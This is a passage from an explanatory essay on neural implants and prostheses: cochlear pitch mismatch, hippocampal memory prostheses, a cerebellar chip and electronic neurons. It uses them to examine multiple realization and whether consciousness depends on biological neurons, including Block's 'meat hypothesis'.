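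Other results are harder to interpret. In *Abnormal Pitch Perception Produced by Cochlear Implant Stimulation*, Zeng, Tang and Lu (2014) tested three implant users with good hearing in the other ear. All three matched their deepest electrode to a tone between 200 and 400 hertz, although one person's array ended about 5 millimetres short of the others'. Their processors' lowest frequencies began at about 300 hertz, so the listeners may have become used to hearing that electrode as a low sound. However, one did not use the implant every day, and the researchers had no measurements from before the supposed adaptation. Marozeau and colleagues did test some listeners twice, and these listeners chose lower base frequencies at 12 months than at three when adjusting a complex sound to match the implant.

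If learning explains the shifts, the same nerve fibres can produce one pitch at first and another later. The perceived pitch would then depend both on which fibres fire and on how learning has changed the rest of the auditory system's response to them.

### Understanding speech despite a mismatch

In *Longitudinal Correlation of Frequency-to-Place Mismatch and Postoperative Speech Perception Outcomes*, Sahara, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) followed 35 adults who had learned to speak before going deaf. All had the same 28-millimetre array and the manufacturer's standard frequency bands. The researchers measured the mismatch at an electrode in the middle of the array and compared it with speech scores, after allowing for age and hearing before surgery. A correlation of −1 would mean that scores fell in exact proportion to the mismatch, and 0 that there was no such relationship.

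| Speech test | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consonants | −0.52 | −0.41 | −0.50 |
| Single syllables | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.40 |
| Words | −0.39 | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Sentences | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.13 |

Only the correlation for consonants at three months remained statistically significant after correction for the 12 comparisons. It had hardly changed at 12 months, and it probably missed significance then because only 27 patients had results. The correlations for words and sentences were weaker at 12 months, which might suggest that patients had adapted. They may still have misheard consonants but become better at working out words from context.

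The mismatch may not have caused the lower scores. It was largest in people whose electrodes were inserted less deeply, and deeper insertion also spreads the electrodes over more of the cochlea, which may help them stimulate more distinct groups of neurons.

### Learning early and learning late

A sensitive period is a stage of development when experience has unusually strong and lasting effects. Children born deaf generally learn spoken language better if they receive an implant in the first few years of life than if they receive it much later. A teenager's poor result with a first implant may therefore reflect years without sound rather than a limit on what electrical stimulation can do.

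Neurons in the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain, can fire in step with electrical pulses only up to a certain rate. According to *Cochlear Implant Research and Development in the Twenty-first Century*, this limit is lower in cats that grew up deaf without stimulation than in cats that grew up with normal hearing or an implant. Regular stimulation in adulthood can restore the limit, so at least some effects of early deafness are reversible.

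The best-known evidence for sensitive periods comes from vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of newborn kittens closed for several months. The kittens then saw poorly through that eye, and most of the neurons tested in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye (Makin and Krakauer, 2023, *Against cortical reorganisation*). Closing an adult cat's eye had much less effect.

Adults who receive visual implants learn mostly to interpret what they see, as the retinal implant users in Paris and London reported. The Spanish volunteer learned to tell her implant's phosphenes from spontaneous ones. Neither case suggests that practice turned phosphenes into anything like natural sight.

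Artificial touch sensations were also stable, staying on the hand for years in all five people with long-term implants. But these people had far less exposure to stimulation than most cochlear implant users. The 168 million pulses they received would take about 470 hours to deliver through one electrode at 100 pulses per second, or about 17 hours per year of implant time. The five women with short cochlear arrays used their implants for an average of 11.5 hours a day. Touch locations might move too if a device constantly paired an electrode with the wrong part of the hand.

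### Does adult cortex take on new jobs?

Many neuroscientists think that cortex can take on a new function when it loses its usual input. *The functional significance of cortical reorganization* cites experienced string players, whose brain maps of the fingers that press the strings are enlarged or otherwise altered. It also describes blind people who read braille with three fingers. Their maps of those fingers are blurred, and they have trouble telling which finger has been touched. *Sensory Deprivation and the Brain*, a 2026 review, still describes the effects of blindness and deafness as functional reorganization.

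Makin and Krakauer argue that true reorganization does not exist. They say it would require a region to receive a new kind of input and perform a computation it does not normally perform, and both changes would have to affect behaviour. They think changes in the strength of existing connections can explain the evidence.

One example comes from mice, whose touch cortex has a separate cluster of cells for each whisker. After researchers destroyed one cluster, some cells in neighbouring clusters came to respond more strongly to the whisker it had served, but only when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on that one. These cells had already responded to that whisker before the injury, and no others began to.

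An experiment on newborn ferrets is harder for Makin and Krakauer to explain. Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eye to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The auditory cortex then developed a map of visual orientations, much like the one in V1. When the researchers later destroyed this area, the ferrets became much worse at detecting lights through the rerouted pathway. Makin and Krakauer reply that detecting a light does not require an orientation map, so the experiment does not show that the ferrets used the new map. This is a fair criticism of the behavioural test, but the map itself is still hard to explain as just a strengthening of what was already there.

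The ferrets were newborn and had undergone drastic surgery, so we can infer little from them about adults with implants. The implant results can be explained without assuming that adult cortex performs a new kind of computation. Even a three-octave change in pitch could occur because later brain areas learn to interpret the same signal differently.

### Cortical dominance and deference

Hurley and Noë distinguish two things that can happen to experience when an area of cortex loses its usual input and begins to receive another. They call it cortical dominance if the person still has the kind of experience that the area normally supports, and cortical deference if the experience changes to suit the new input.

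Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance is a person who has lost an arm and, when touched on the face, also feels a touch on the missing arm. They suggest that signals from the face have spread into the arm's part of the touch cortex, which still produces feelings of an arm.

Their main example of deference is braille reading, which activates the visual cortex in people who have been blind from birth or early childhood. When researchers disrupted that activity with magnetic pulses, the readers made mistakes and felt that dots were missing or added. The same pulses did not affect touch in sighted people.

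Both examples look weaker now. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* notes that later research has challenged the idea that signals from the face take over the missing hand's area. Makin, Scholz and colleagues (2015), in *Reassessing cortical reorganization in the primary sensorimotor cortex following arm amputation*, also found that pain in a missing arm did not depend on such remapping. Makin and Krakauer point out that pulses over the visual cortex disrupted braille reading more than pulses over the hand area of the touch cortex, which would be surprising if the visual cortex were only helping with touch. Pulses over the visual cortex also interfere with understanding words, and their effects spread to other areas.

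The distinction still helps us understand implants. Stimulation of the touch cortex resembles dominance, because people feel sensations in a hand even though the signal comes from an electrode. The pitch shifts resemble deference, because the sound moves towards the frequency that the processor assigns. The comparison is loose, since Hurley and Noë define the terms for areas of cortex, not nerve fibres. But it suggests that experience can adjust to a new source of input even in adults, and that deference may not require a change early in life.

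### Plasticity and multiple realization

Some philosophers think plasticity shows that one kind of mental state can have several kinds of physical realizer. The argument is:

1. After an injury or a loss of input, a person can have the same kind of mental state as before.
2. A relevantly different kind of physical process now realizes that state.
3. Therefore, that kind of mental state is not identical to any one kind of physical process.

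Maimon and Hemmo (2022), in *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, examine several cases and find that each fails to satisfy one of the first two premises. For instance, when a stroke damages language areas in the left hemisphere, matching areas in the right often become more active. But these areas and their connections already existed, and the stroke only released them from inhibition. The right hemisphere also restores language poorly, and people who recover well usually regain activity on the left.

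Maimon and Hemmo argue that braille reading does not show one mental state with two kinds of realizer. If blind readers have visual experiences, then those experiences accompany activity in the visual cortex, just as they do in sighted people. If their experiences are not visual, then blind and sighted people are not in the same mental state. They add that sighted people who wear a blindfold for several days also begin to use their visual cortex for touch. This stops almost as soon as the blindfold comes off, which suggests that the connections already existed.

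However, they require the realizers to share no relevant physical property, and two processes in the same brain will always share the basic properties of neurons. Plasticity could therefore hardly meet their standard, even if a completely different circuit took over.

They also argue that if the same visual cortex activity went with different experiences, mental states would not depend on physical ones. But a brain scan can show that an area is active in two people without showing that its activity is the same in detail. Hurley and Noë similarly say that activity in the same area can have different neural properties.

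Even if the argument from plasticity succeeded, it would show only that different living circuits can realize the same experience, not that silicon could. Its failure does not support substrate dependence either, because none of these cases tests whether a non-living system can realize experience.

### Separating the device from learning

A user's first percepts are useful evidence because the user has had no time to learn from the device. For example, some people spontaneously felt an edge when researchers stimulated several points in their touch cortex. Monkeys recognized letters made of phosphenes within a few trials, although they had already practised with visible letters. These results show that existing tissue can organize some artificial signals without long training, but they do not rule out changes during years of blindness or paralysis. In hearing, researchers can also match an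 electrode's pitch to a natural tone before they first switch on the speech processor.

If researchers keep the device's settings fixed and test the user repeatedly, any change in what the user perceives probably comes from the user's tissue or from where the electrode meets it. Sahara and colleagues' patients all kept the standard frequency bands, but the team did not have details of other adjustments that audiologists made during the year.

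Researchers can also change the device and compare the results within one person. Dorman's team combined currents to stimulate beyond the deepest electrode in two people with short arrays. The participants' matches then had formants about 100 hertz lower, although the audible difference was very small. Plasticity is unlikely to explain such an immediate change.

In longer comparisons, people may prefer whichever setting they learned first. Lambriks, van Hoof and colleagues (2023), in *Imaging-based frequency mapping for cochlear implants*, avoided this problem by giving 14 adults two processors from the first day. One used standard frequency bands, and the other used bands chosen to match each electrode's position in the cochlea as closely as possible. For three months, participants wore one processor each day according to a random schedule, without knowing which was which.

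On average, the standard bands gave better results on every measure, and only two people preferred the matched ones. But *Anatomy-based fitting improves speech perception in noise for cochlear implant recipients* reports a benefit from matching in people with single-sided deafness. Place may still matter despite Lambriks and colleagues' result, because an exact match would have lost low frequencies that matter for speech, so the researchers had to compromise on the match. Switching every day may also have kept participants from adapting fully to either set of bands.

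## Has a device ever replaced a working brain circuit?

Experimental devices have taken over the work of small neural circuits in rats and lobsters, but none has yet done this for a circuit that plausibly realizes an experience. The best-known human device, a memory prosthesis, assists a hippocampus that still works. The hippocampus is a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need to form lasting memories of events.

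A sensory implant has the outside world on one side and the nervous system on the other. A device that replaces a circuit within the brain has living tissue on both sides, so it has to turn signals from one area into signals that another can use, as *Extraction and restoration of hippocampal spatial memories with non-linear dynamical modeling* explains. Such a device should meet four conditions before it counts as a real replacement:

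1. The native circuit is gone or silent. Otherwise its own neurons may be doing the work.
2. The device takes the circuit's inputs. One that plays the same pulses whatever the brain is doing has not taken over the job of responding to those inputs.
3. The device supplies the circuit's outputs, in a form that the next cells can use.
4. The function returns only while the device runs. If it continues with the device off, other tissue may have recovered or taken over.

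A cochlear implant can at least roughly meet all four for the hair cells. Meeting them for a circuit inside the brain is harder.

### Predicting one area's spikes from another's

Theodore Berger, Dong Song, Sam Deadwyler and Robert Hampson have led work on a hippocampal prosthesis for more than two decades. In the hippocampus, area CA3 sends signals to area CA1, which passes them on to other parts of the brain. The prosthesis records spikes in CA3, predicts the spikes that CA1 should produce in response, and stimulates CA1 in the predicted pattern. The University of Southern California (USC) reports that the predictions are accurate in rodents and that the team has designed a chip to compute them.

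The predictions come from a nonlinear multi-input, multi-output (MIMO) model. Its inputs are the spikes of many CA3 neurons and its outputs are the spikes of many CA1 neurons. The team fits it to recordings from both areas during a memory task. For each CA1 neuron, the model calculates a total at every time step:

w(t) = u(t) + a(t) + ε(t).

Here u is the combined effect of recent CA3 spikes, a is the after-effect of the CA1 neuron's own recent spikes, and ε is random noise. The neuron fires when w(t) reaches a threshold, θ.

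The first term is

u(t) = k₀ + Σₙ Σ_τ kₙ(τ) xₙ(t − τ) + terms for pairs of spikes,

where xₙ(t − τ) is 1 if CA3 neuron n fired τ steps ago and 0 if it did not. The weight kₙ(τ) measures how strongly a spike of that age still pushes the CA1 neuron towards firing. The pair terms make the model nonlinear, because they let two spikes together have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects.

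Suppose two CA3 neurons, A and B, feed one CA1 neuron with a threshold of 1. (These numbers are invented.) A recent spike from A adds 0.5, one from B adds 0.4, and the pair adds another 0.3. If the CA1 neuron has just fired, that subtracts 0.6. Ignoring noise, the model predicts:

| Recent spikes | Total | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A only | 0.5 | Silent |
| A and B | 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.2 | Spike |
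| A and B, just after a CA1 spike | 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6 | Silent |

Without the pair term, A and B together would reach only 0.9, and the model would miss the spike. Noise turns each prediction into a probability:

P(spike) = Φ[(u + a − θ) / σ],

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. If σ is 0.2, the probability of a spike in the second row is Φ(1), or about 84%. In the third row it is Φ(−2), or about 2%.

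The weights in these equations only summarize how CA1's firing depended on CA3's in the past. None of the terms represents an ion channel or a neurotransmitter.

### Rats with a blocked hippocampus

Berger's team first tested the prosthesis in rats. A rat pressed whichever of two levers the researchers presented, waited, and then, when both appeared, had to remember which one it had pressed and press the other. *A cortical neural prosthesis for restoring and enhancing memory* (2011) reports that the rats performed worse when the team used a drug to interfere with signalling between neurons in the hippocampus. Stimulating CA1 with patterns derived from the model improved their performance again. The same kind of stimulation also helped rats that had not received the drug.

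In the 2011 experiment, the drugged rats received stored patterns based on earlier successful trials. The device did not have to compute the right output from the signals CA3 was sending at that moment, so the result does not show that it met the second condition. *Reverse Engineering the Brain* (Berger, Song and colleagues, 2012) nevertheless describes this work as restoring behaviour with the model's predictions after CA1 was blocked.

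It met the third condition only in part, because the electrodes made CA1's own cells fire, and those cells passed the signal on. The drug had disrupted communication between neurons but left the neurons in place. At most, the device replaced the step that turns CA3's activity into CA1's. This is still more than a sensory implant does, because that step lies entirely within the brain.

### Human memory trials

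The first human trial, in 2018, involved eight people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two tests. In the first, patients saw a simple image, such as a block of colour, and after a short delay had to pick it out from four or five images. In the second, they saw distinctive photographs and had to recognize them up to 75 minutes later.

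The team recorded from the hippocampus while patients did the task and fitted a model to the trials the patients got right. It then stimulated the hippocampus with the model's patterns while patients did the task again. Performance improved by 37% on the first test and 35% on the second. These are relative gains, so someone who normally recognized 50 photographs out of 100 would recognize about 68.

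Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory*, analysed 25 patients from the same pool as the 2018 trial, so their study is not a fully independent replication. Patients saw an image and received four seconds of stimulation on about two thirds of the trials. At least 15 minutes after the session ended, they rated how familiar each image looked among others. Eleven patients received patterns from the MIMO model, and their average scores were:

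| Patients | No stimulation | Model's pattern | Random pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impaired memory (5) | 54.9% | 73.1% | 40.3% |
| Normal memory (6) | 77.1% | 88.2% | 73.3% |

The arrangement of the pulses probably mattered, because the random patterns had the same limit of 20 pulses per second on a channel and did not help. Constant high-frequency stimulation of the hippocampus often makes memory worse, and Roeder and colleagues suggest that their method may also work partly because it stays within this limit.

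The team also tested a simpler method in which each patient received one fixed stimulation pattern for each category of image, such as animals or tools. Average scores rose from 65.2% to 77.8% in people with impaired memory and from 71.4% to 80.9% in the others. These figures overstate the method's benefit because the researchers left out images of buildings after finding that stimulation consistently worsened memory for them.

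A later study of the fixed patterns, *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic* (Roeder, She and colleagues, 2024), included buildings and had much weaker results. It tested 14 patients and analysed 67 combinations of patient and category. Memory improved significantly in nine combinations and worsened significantly in five. With all categories combined, three patients improved and four got worse. With only six or seven matching stimulated trials per category for each patient, the study had about a 10% chance of detecting a real effect in any one combination.

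The results were better in the six patients who had impaired memory and received stimulation on both sides of the brain, five of whom improved in at least one category. But choosing the most successful subgroup after seeing the results can make a treatment look better than it is. Patterns meant for a different category also improved memory in seven of the 67 combinations, so the patterns were less specific than the team had intended.

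The evidence had not become much stronger by 2026. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* that researchers still have to establish whether the 2018 result holds in larger groups and on other tasks. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, another 2026 review, calls memory prostheses "still largely exploratory".

### An aid to a working hippocampus

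Even if the improvements are real, the human device did not replace the hippocampus. Patients remembered many images without stimulation, and any memory impairment they had was moderate at worst. Random pulses also lowered the scores of people with impaired memory, which suggests the pulses disrupted a process that was still working. In 2018, Hampson described the device as a boost to a person's own memory, "not as a replacement" for it.

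The device was also off during the recognition test. It stimulated the hippocampus while the patient looked at an image, and the patient's own brain then had to store the memory and retrieve it later. The fourth condition is therefore not met.

It is unclear whether the device met the second condition. According to the 2022 paper, a preprogrammed script imitated the models, but according to the 2024 paper, the MIMO model calculated patterns live from the patient's neural activity. The fixed patterns did not meet that condition, because they depended on the image's category and not on CA3's activity.

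A true replacement would also have to be trained differently. The team built each patient's model from recordings of successful memory formation, which a person with a badly damaged hippocampus may be unable to provide. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2022 paper and say that a true prosthesis would have to replace the hippocampus's output, not just bypass damage.

### An artificial circuit that learns to time a blink

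Researchers working on the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement, have come closer to real replacement. They chose a simple kind of learning called eyeblink conditioning, in which a puff of air hits an animal's eye a few hundred milliseconds after it hears a tone. After many repetitions, the tone alone makes the animal blink at about the time the puff would arrive.

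Animals can learn this blink response without a telencephalon, the part of the brain that includes the cerebral cortex, but not without a cerebellum, according to *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents*. Signals about the tone and the puff reach the cerebellum by separate routes. On the standard account, repeated pairing weakens the synapses that carry the tone signal to Purkinje cells, which normally inhibit the cells that trigger the blink. After training, the tone makes the Purkinje cells pause their firing, and the eyelid closes.

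Herreros, Giovannucci and colleagues (2014), in *A Cerebellar Neuroprosthetic System*, built a computer model of this circuit and connected it to the brains of anaesthetized rats. The model received signals from the pathways into the cerebellum, and its output controlled stimulation on the cerebellum's output side. With it connected, a rat could learn the blink, retain it, and lose it after the tone repeatedly came without the puff. Learning was not fully reliable because the recorded signals changed over time, so the team developed an improved model and tested it on recordings.

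Four members of that team and two other researchers later put the learning rules on a chip, described in *A neuro-inspired model-based closed-loop neuroprosthesis*. The chip started without the response and learned it from the pairing of the two signals, as a cerebellum would. Unlike the hippocampal model, it did not need recordings of the native circuit working correctly.

The researchers used general anaesthesia to silence the native circuit. Anaesthetised rats do not produce conditioned blinks on their own, so the blinks had to come from the artificial circuit. The researchers argue that this is cleaner than damaging the cerebellum, because a rat with damage might use spared tissue or compensate in another way.

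This experiment meets all four conditions for one narrow function. But the cerebellum was still there, and the test did not show that the chip could do any of the cerebellum's other jobs. More importantly, the rats were presumably unconscious, so even a perfect replacement could not have shown what happens to an animal's experience when a chip takes over part of its brain.

### Electronic neurons among living ones

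The lobster has a much simpler circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls its stomach muscles. Some of these neurons fire in a repeating sequence called the pyloric rhythm, which researchers can study in a dish because it can continue outside the body.

In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms* (2000), Attila Szücs and colleagues built an electronic neuron, a circuit that fired in bursts like those of lobster neurons. They connected it to living lobster neurons through an artificial synapse that carried signals both ways. After they had isolated neurons from the rest of the lobster's circuit and the normal rhythm had broken down, adding the electronic neuron restored the rhythm, even when the electronic neuron fired irregularly on its own.

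In this experiment, the living neurons and the artificial neuron influenced each other. A replacement for part of the cortex would also have to respond to the effects of its own output, because connections there run in both directions. But the restored rhythm shows only that the artificial neuron could do what the rhythm required. It may not have reproduced the original neuron's responses to hormones, for example, or its slow changes over days.

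Newer artificial neurons use components that behave more like living ones, but they have not yet gone further than earlier devices in replacing brain circuits. *Advances in neuroprostheses* describes a system by Gerasimova and colleagues in which two electronic oscillators are linked by a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the signals that have passed through it. Each oscillator follows a simplified set of equations for how a neuron spikes. The system's stimulation evoked electrical responses in living tissue but did not restore a lost function.

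Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values*, made an artificial neuron whose voltages and energy use are close to those of a real one. When connected to living cells, it responded to changes in their activity in real time. Its low voltages could make it easier to connect electronics to tissue without amplifying every signal. But the device did not take over a function that living neurons had lost.

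By the four conditions, the cases compare as follows:

| Device | Native circuit gone or silent | Takes its inputs | Supplies its outputs | Function needs the device |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hippocampal prosthesis in rats | Partly blocked | Not shown during the block | Through living CA1 cells | Only the improvement |
| Hippocampal prosthesis in people | No | Unclear | Through living CA1 cells | No |
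| Artificial cerebellar circuit in rats | Silenced by anaesthesia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic neuron in lobster ganglion | Yes, for the missing cells | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gerasimova and colleagues' system | No | Not shown | Not shown | No function tested |

### Why a restored memory is not a restored experience

People can have experiences without forming lasting memories of them. The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed much of the hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still see, feel pain, hold a conversation and take part in experiments. If someone can remain conscious without a working hippocampus, a device that replaced it could leave untouched the parts of the brain that most experiences depend on.

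The hippocampus may still contribute to some kinds of experience. In 2007, Demis Hassabis and colleagues found that people with hippocampal damage had trouble imagining new scenes, which they described as disconnected fragments. If a complete hippocampal prosthesis restored rich mental scenes, that would be more relevant to whether experience depends on biological neurons than a better score on a recognition test. It would not settle the question, because the hippocampus might only supply the material for a scene that other areas make conscious.

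The blink is even less closely tied to experience. Animals can learn it without a cerebral cortex, and people with damage to the cerebellum have trouble learning it but are still conscious. The lobster experiment used only a ganglion in a dish.

These cases count against the claim that no artificial part could ever do a neuron's job in a living circuit. But supporters of substrate dependence can accept that a chip can time a blink and still deny that it could be part of the physical basis of pain.

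### The same job in a different way

Some philosophers would treat the cerebellar chip as an example of multiple realization, in which different physical kinds realize the same function. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think that philosophers accept such examples too easily. In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), they set out a test with four parts:

1. One way of classifying things puts the two systems in the same kind.
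2. Another puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that make them different in the second classification are among those that make them the same in the first.
4. This difference is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Two corkscrews of the same design, one steel and one aluminium, fail the test because both metals help pull the cork in the same way, by being rigid. A lever corkscrew and a straight-pull one are a better example because they remove the cork in different ways.

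The chip and the cerebellum both learn to time a blink, so they pass the first part. Whether they pass the third depends on how detailed the comparison is. The chip's designers copied the cerebellum's learning rules, so at that level the two work the same way. At a finer level, a synapse weakens through chemical changes in a cell, while the chip changes an electrical quantity in a circuit. Those changes help explain why each system learns, so someone interested in the mechanism could count the two systems as relevantly different.

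The hippocampal model is in one way a better candidate for multiple realization, because its designers did not try to copy the biological mechanism. It predicts spikes from statistical weights. It is a weaker candidate in another way, because no experiment has shown that it performs the whole function of the tissue between CA3 and CA1, which it would have to do to count as a second realizer of that function.

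Polger and Shapiro, in *The Puzzling Resilience of Multiple Realization*, reject the argument that all these devices pass automatically because the brain is a kind of computer and different machines can run the same program. Leaving physical details out of a description doesn't show that they don't matter. Physicists ignore many properties of a ball when they calculate how it rolls down a slope, but nobody concludes that its acceleration is multiply realized. Even digestion can be described as a function from undigested to digested food, and that doesn't make the stomach a computer.

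They also object to defining computation as a process that can run in any suitable medium, because calling the mind computational would then already assume that other media could support it. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who defends such a definition, argues that only differences along certain dimensions of a signal, such as the timing of spikes, matter to neural computation. The cerebellar chip gives his claim some support for one function, because the rats' blinks depended on signals that passed through silicon, but it gives no support for extending the claim to experience.

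If the chip failed Polger and Shapiro's test, that would not support substrate dependence either. If the chip and the cerebellum count as the same kind of realizer because their material differences are irrelevant, then timing a blink does not require living tissue.

Identity theorists, who hold that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, could also respond to a successful replacement by saying that pain can be one physical process in humans and another in molluscs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Lewis's comparison with a lottery, where the winning number can be 03 one week and 61 the next without contradiction. This reply would be harder to defend for a device inside a person, because the same person would have the state before and after the operation. Identity theorists could answer that a part-silicon brain belongs to a new type, but they would then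 have to explain why a state that played exactly the same role for the same person had become a different physical kind without becoming a different kind of mental state.

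## Which features of native neurons have implants shown to be unnecessary?

Implants have shown that people can have experiences without living sensory receptors, the first synapses of a sensory pathway or a natural pattern of spikes. They have shown much less about whether experience requires transmitter chemistry, dendrites, glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells), electromagnetic fields or metabolism, because no device has removed any of these from a part of the brain that plausibly realizes an experience.

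A feature can be unnecessary at one stage of a pathway and essential at another, so the table gives the stage at which each device acts. For example, hearing does not need the metabolism of hair cells, but it may need the metabolism of cortical neurons.

| Feature | What a device does to it | Stage | What people still experience | What stays native downstream |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory receptors | A cochlear implant takes over from the hair cells | Cochlea | Speech and other sounds | Everything from the auditory nerve onward |
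| First synapses | PRIMA bypasses the synapses between photoreceptors and bipolar cells | Retina | White lines and letters | Everything from the bipolar cells onward |
| Natural spike timing | A cochlear implant imposes its own pulse rate | Auditory nerve | Speech, but often not melodies | Brainstem to cortex |
| Selective recruitment of cells | Electrodes excite neighbouring cells whatever those cells normally respond to | Visual and touch cortex | Phosphenes, touches and edges | Surrounding cortex and later areas |
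| Transmitter chemistry | A cochlear implant replaces the hair cells' release of transmitter with a current | Cochlea | Sounds | All later chemical synapses |
| Dendritic integration | The Argus II starts spikes in axons without any input through the cells' dendrites | Retina | Streaks of light | The dendrites of all later cells |
| Glia | Electrodes damage or displace nearby glia | Visual and touch cortex | Phosphenes and touches | Almost all other glia |
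| Electromagnetic fields | Electrodes add strong, brief fields | Visual and touch cortex | Phosphenes and touches | The brain's own field, except near the electrode during a pulse |
| Metabolism | A battery supplies the energy for detecting sound | Cochlea | Sounds | The metabolism of every neuron that carries the signal |

### Firing without the natural pattern

The evidence is clearest for receptors and first synapses, because some implant users have none left that work. It is less clear for spike timing, because an implant disturbs the timing without abolishing it. With some processors, the pulse rate carries no information about a tone. Users can still follow speech, but many cannot hear a tune. Natural timing in the auditory nerve therefore seems unnecessary for hearing, though it may be necessary for hearing music normally.

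Similarly, people felt edges on their skin even though the electrodes did not selectively stimulate the cells that respond most strongly to edges. But activity spreading from the electrodes may have recruited those cells.

In all these cases, neurons fire for an unnatural reason and then affect one another in the ordinary way. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025) describes a computer simulation that also removes the neurons' ordinary effects on one another. The simulated visual system had two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire, while red light activated one node and made only one neuron fire. The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage during green light, then replayed the recording with a simulated voltage clamp, which injects whatever current will keep a neuron at a chosen voltage.

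When the researchers replayed the green recording during red light, all five neurons fired as if the light were green. When they replayed it during green light, the neurons were already firing as they had in the recording, so the clamp injected no current. But the clamp would have prevented the neurons from responding differently if the light had changed. Their activity was the same as before, but the system no longer performed the same computation, because a computation includes what would happen with other inputs. The researchers see this as a problem for the view that consciousness arises from computation, since the clamp would then have to change the experience without changing the brain's activity.

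No implant controls the firing of every neuron involved. An electrode in V1 makes some cells fire but leaves the rest free to respond, so we cannot learn from phosphenes whether the right pattern of firing would be enough by itself to produce experience.

### Block's case for electrochemical mechanisms

Implants have barely tested whether consciousness depends on the mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, Ned Block accepts that the brain computes but proposes that consciousness may also depend on these mechanisms, an idea he calls the "meat hypothesis". An electronic calculator and a machine with gears can do the same sum by different mechanisms, but Block suggests that a difference in mechanism might matter to experience.

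Block's main candidate is the brain's combination of electrical and chemical signalling. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, explain that chemical signals can be diffuse, graded and long-lasting, unlike spikes. Block also draws on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who thinks that large-scale rhythms may help to unify experience. Godfrey-Smith (2026) distinguishes these rhythms from the exchange of spikes and transmitters between individual cells. Waves of ions in the fluid around neurons help to drive the rhythms, and a digital chip that copied only the spikes would lack these waves.

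The particular ions do not matter on this view. On the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, Block says that neurons might work with other ions and that he is "not a substrate dependence person". He uses "substrate" to mean only the material. If the term also covers physical mechanisms, his hypothesis is a form of substrate dependence. He calls the electrochemical idea "just a speculation" and gives equal odds to judging other beings by their computations and judging them by the underlying mechanisms.

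Implants hardly test this hypothesis. A cochlear implant replaces one chemical signal, from the hair cell to the nerve, but the rest of the auditory pathway to the cortex still uses chemical synapses. The hippocampal and cerebellar prostheses came closer by standing in for signalling between neurons inside the brain. But the experiments in which the native signalling was blocked or silent used rats, and nobody learned anything about the rats' experience.

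### What comb jellies add

Block's evidence comes from evolution. A genetic study in 2023 supported the idea that the lineage of comb jellies, or ctenophores, which are transparent sea animals, was the first to split from all other animals. Another study that year suggested that, in at least one stage of life, their nervous system is electrical except where it meets sensory cells and the cells that carry out movements. Complex animals, including every animal that people usually consider a good candidate for consciousness, evolved from animals with electrochemical nervous systems, not from comb jellies. Block concludes that electrochemical signalling may have made consciousness possible.

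In the second study, *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution* (2023), Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of a young comb jelly in three dimensions, including five neurons from the net beneath its skin. A single continuous membrane joined all five, so there were no gaps for transmitters to cross. The team found no chemical or electrical synapses between them.

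Calling the net "purely electrical" still overstates the finding. It has chemical synapses onto the cells that beat the swimming hairs, and some sensory cells have chemical synapses onto it. Its neurons also contain packets of signalling chemicals called neuropeptides, which Burkhardt and colleagues suggest the net may release into the surrounding jelly. They do not know how signals travel through the net. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that nobody yet knows how common such fused nets are across species and stages of development.

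Comb jellies are not the only animals with nerve nets that lack ordinary chemical synapses. *Revisiting nerve nets* (Jokura and Jékely, 2026) describes a reconstruction of the inner nerve net of a small *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish. The net's 20 neurons touch through interlocking protrusions that contain no packets of transmitter, and they probably pass current directly to one another. *Hydra* belongs to a group more closely related to us than comb jellies are, and its outer net does have chemical synapses. One animal can therefore have both kinds of signalling, so the distinction between electrical and electrochemical lineages is less sharp than Block's argument requires.

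The family tree is also uncertain, because sponges, which have no neurons, may have split off before comb jellies. *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* questions the statistics behind the 2023 genetic result, and the review *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* describes the dispute as having no foreseeable end. Block acknowledges the uncertainty but guesses that most biologists would still call comb jellies an evolutionary dead end. That description fits poorly, since comb jellies have survived for more than 500 million years. The two lineages also differ in many ways besides their synapses, so one comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

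### Better computation or something more?

Even if chemical synapses made complex animals possible, they may have done so by improving computation. They let neurons inhibit one another and adjust the strength of their connections, which is useful for learning. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), Block considers both advantages, noting that some electrical synapses can also inhibit but that learning in brains requires chemical ones.

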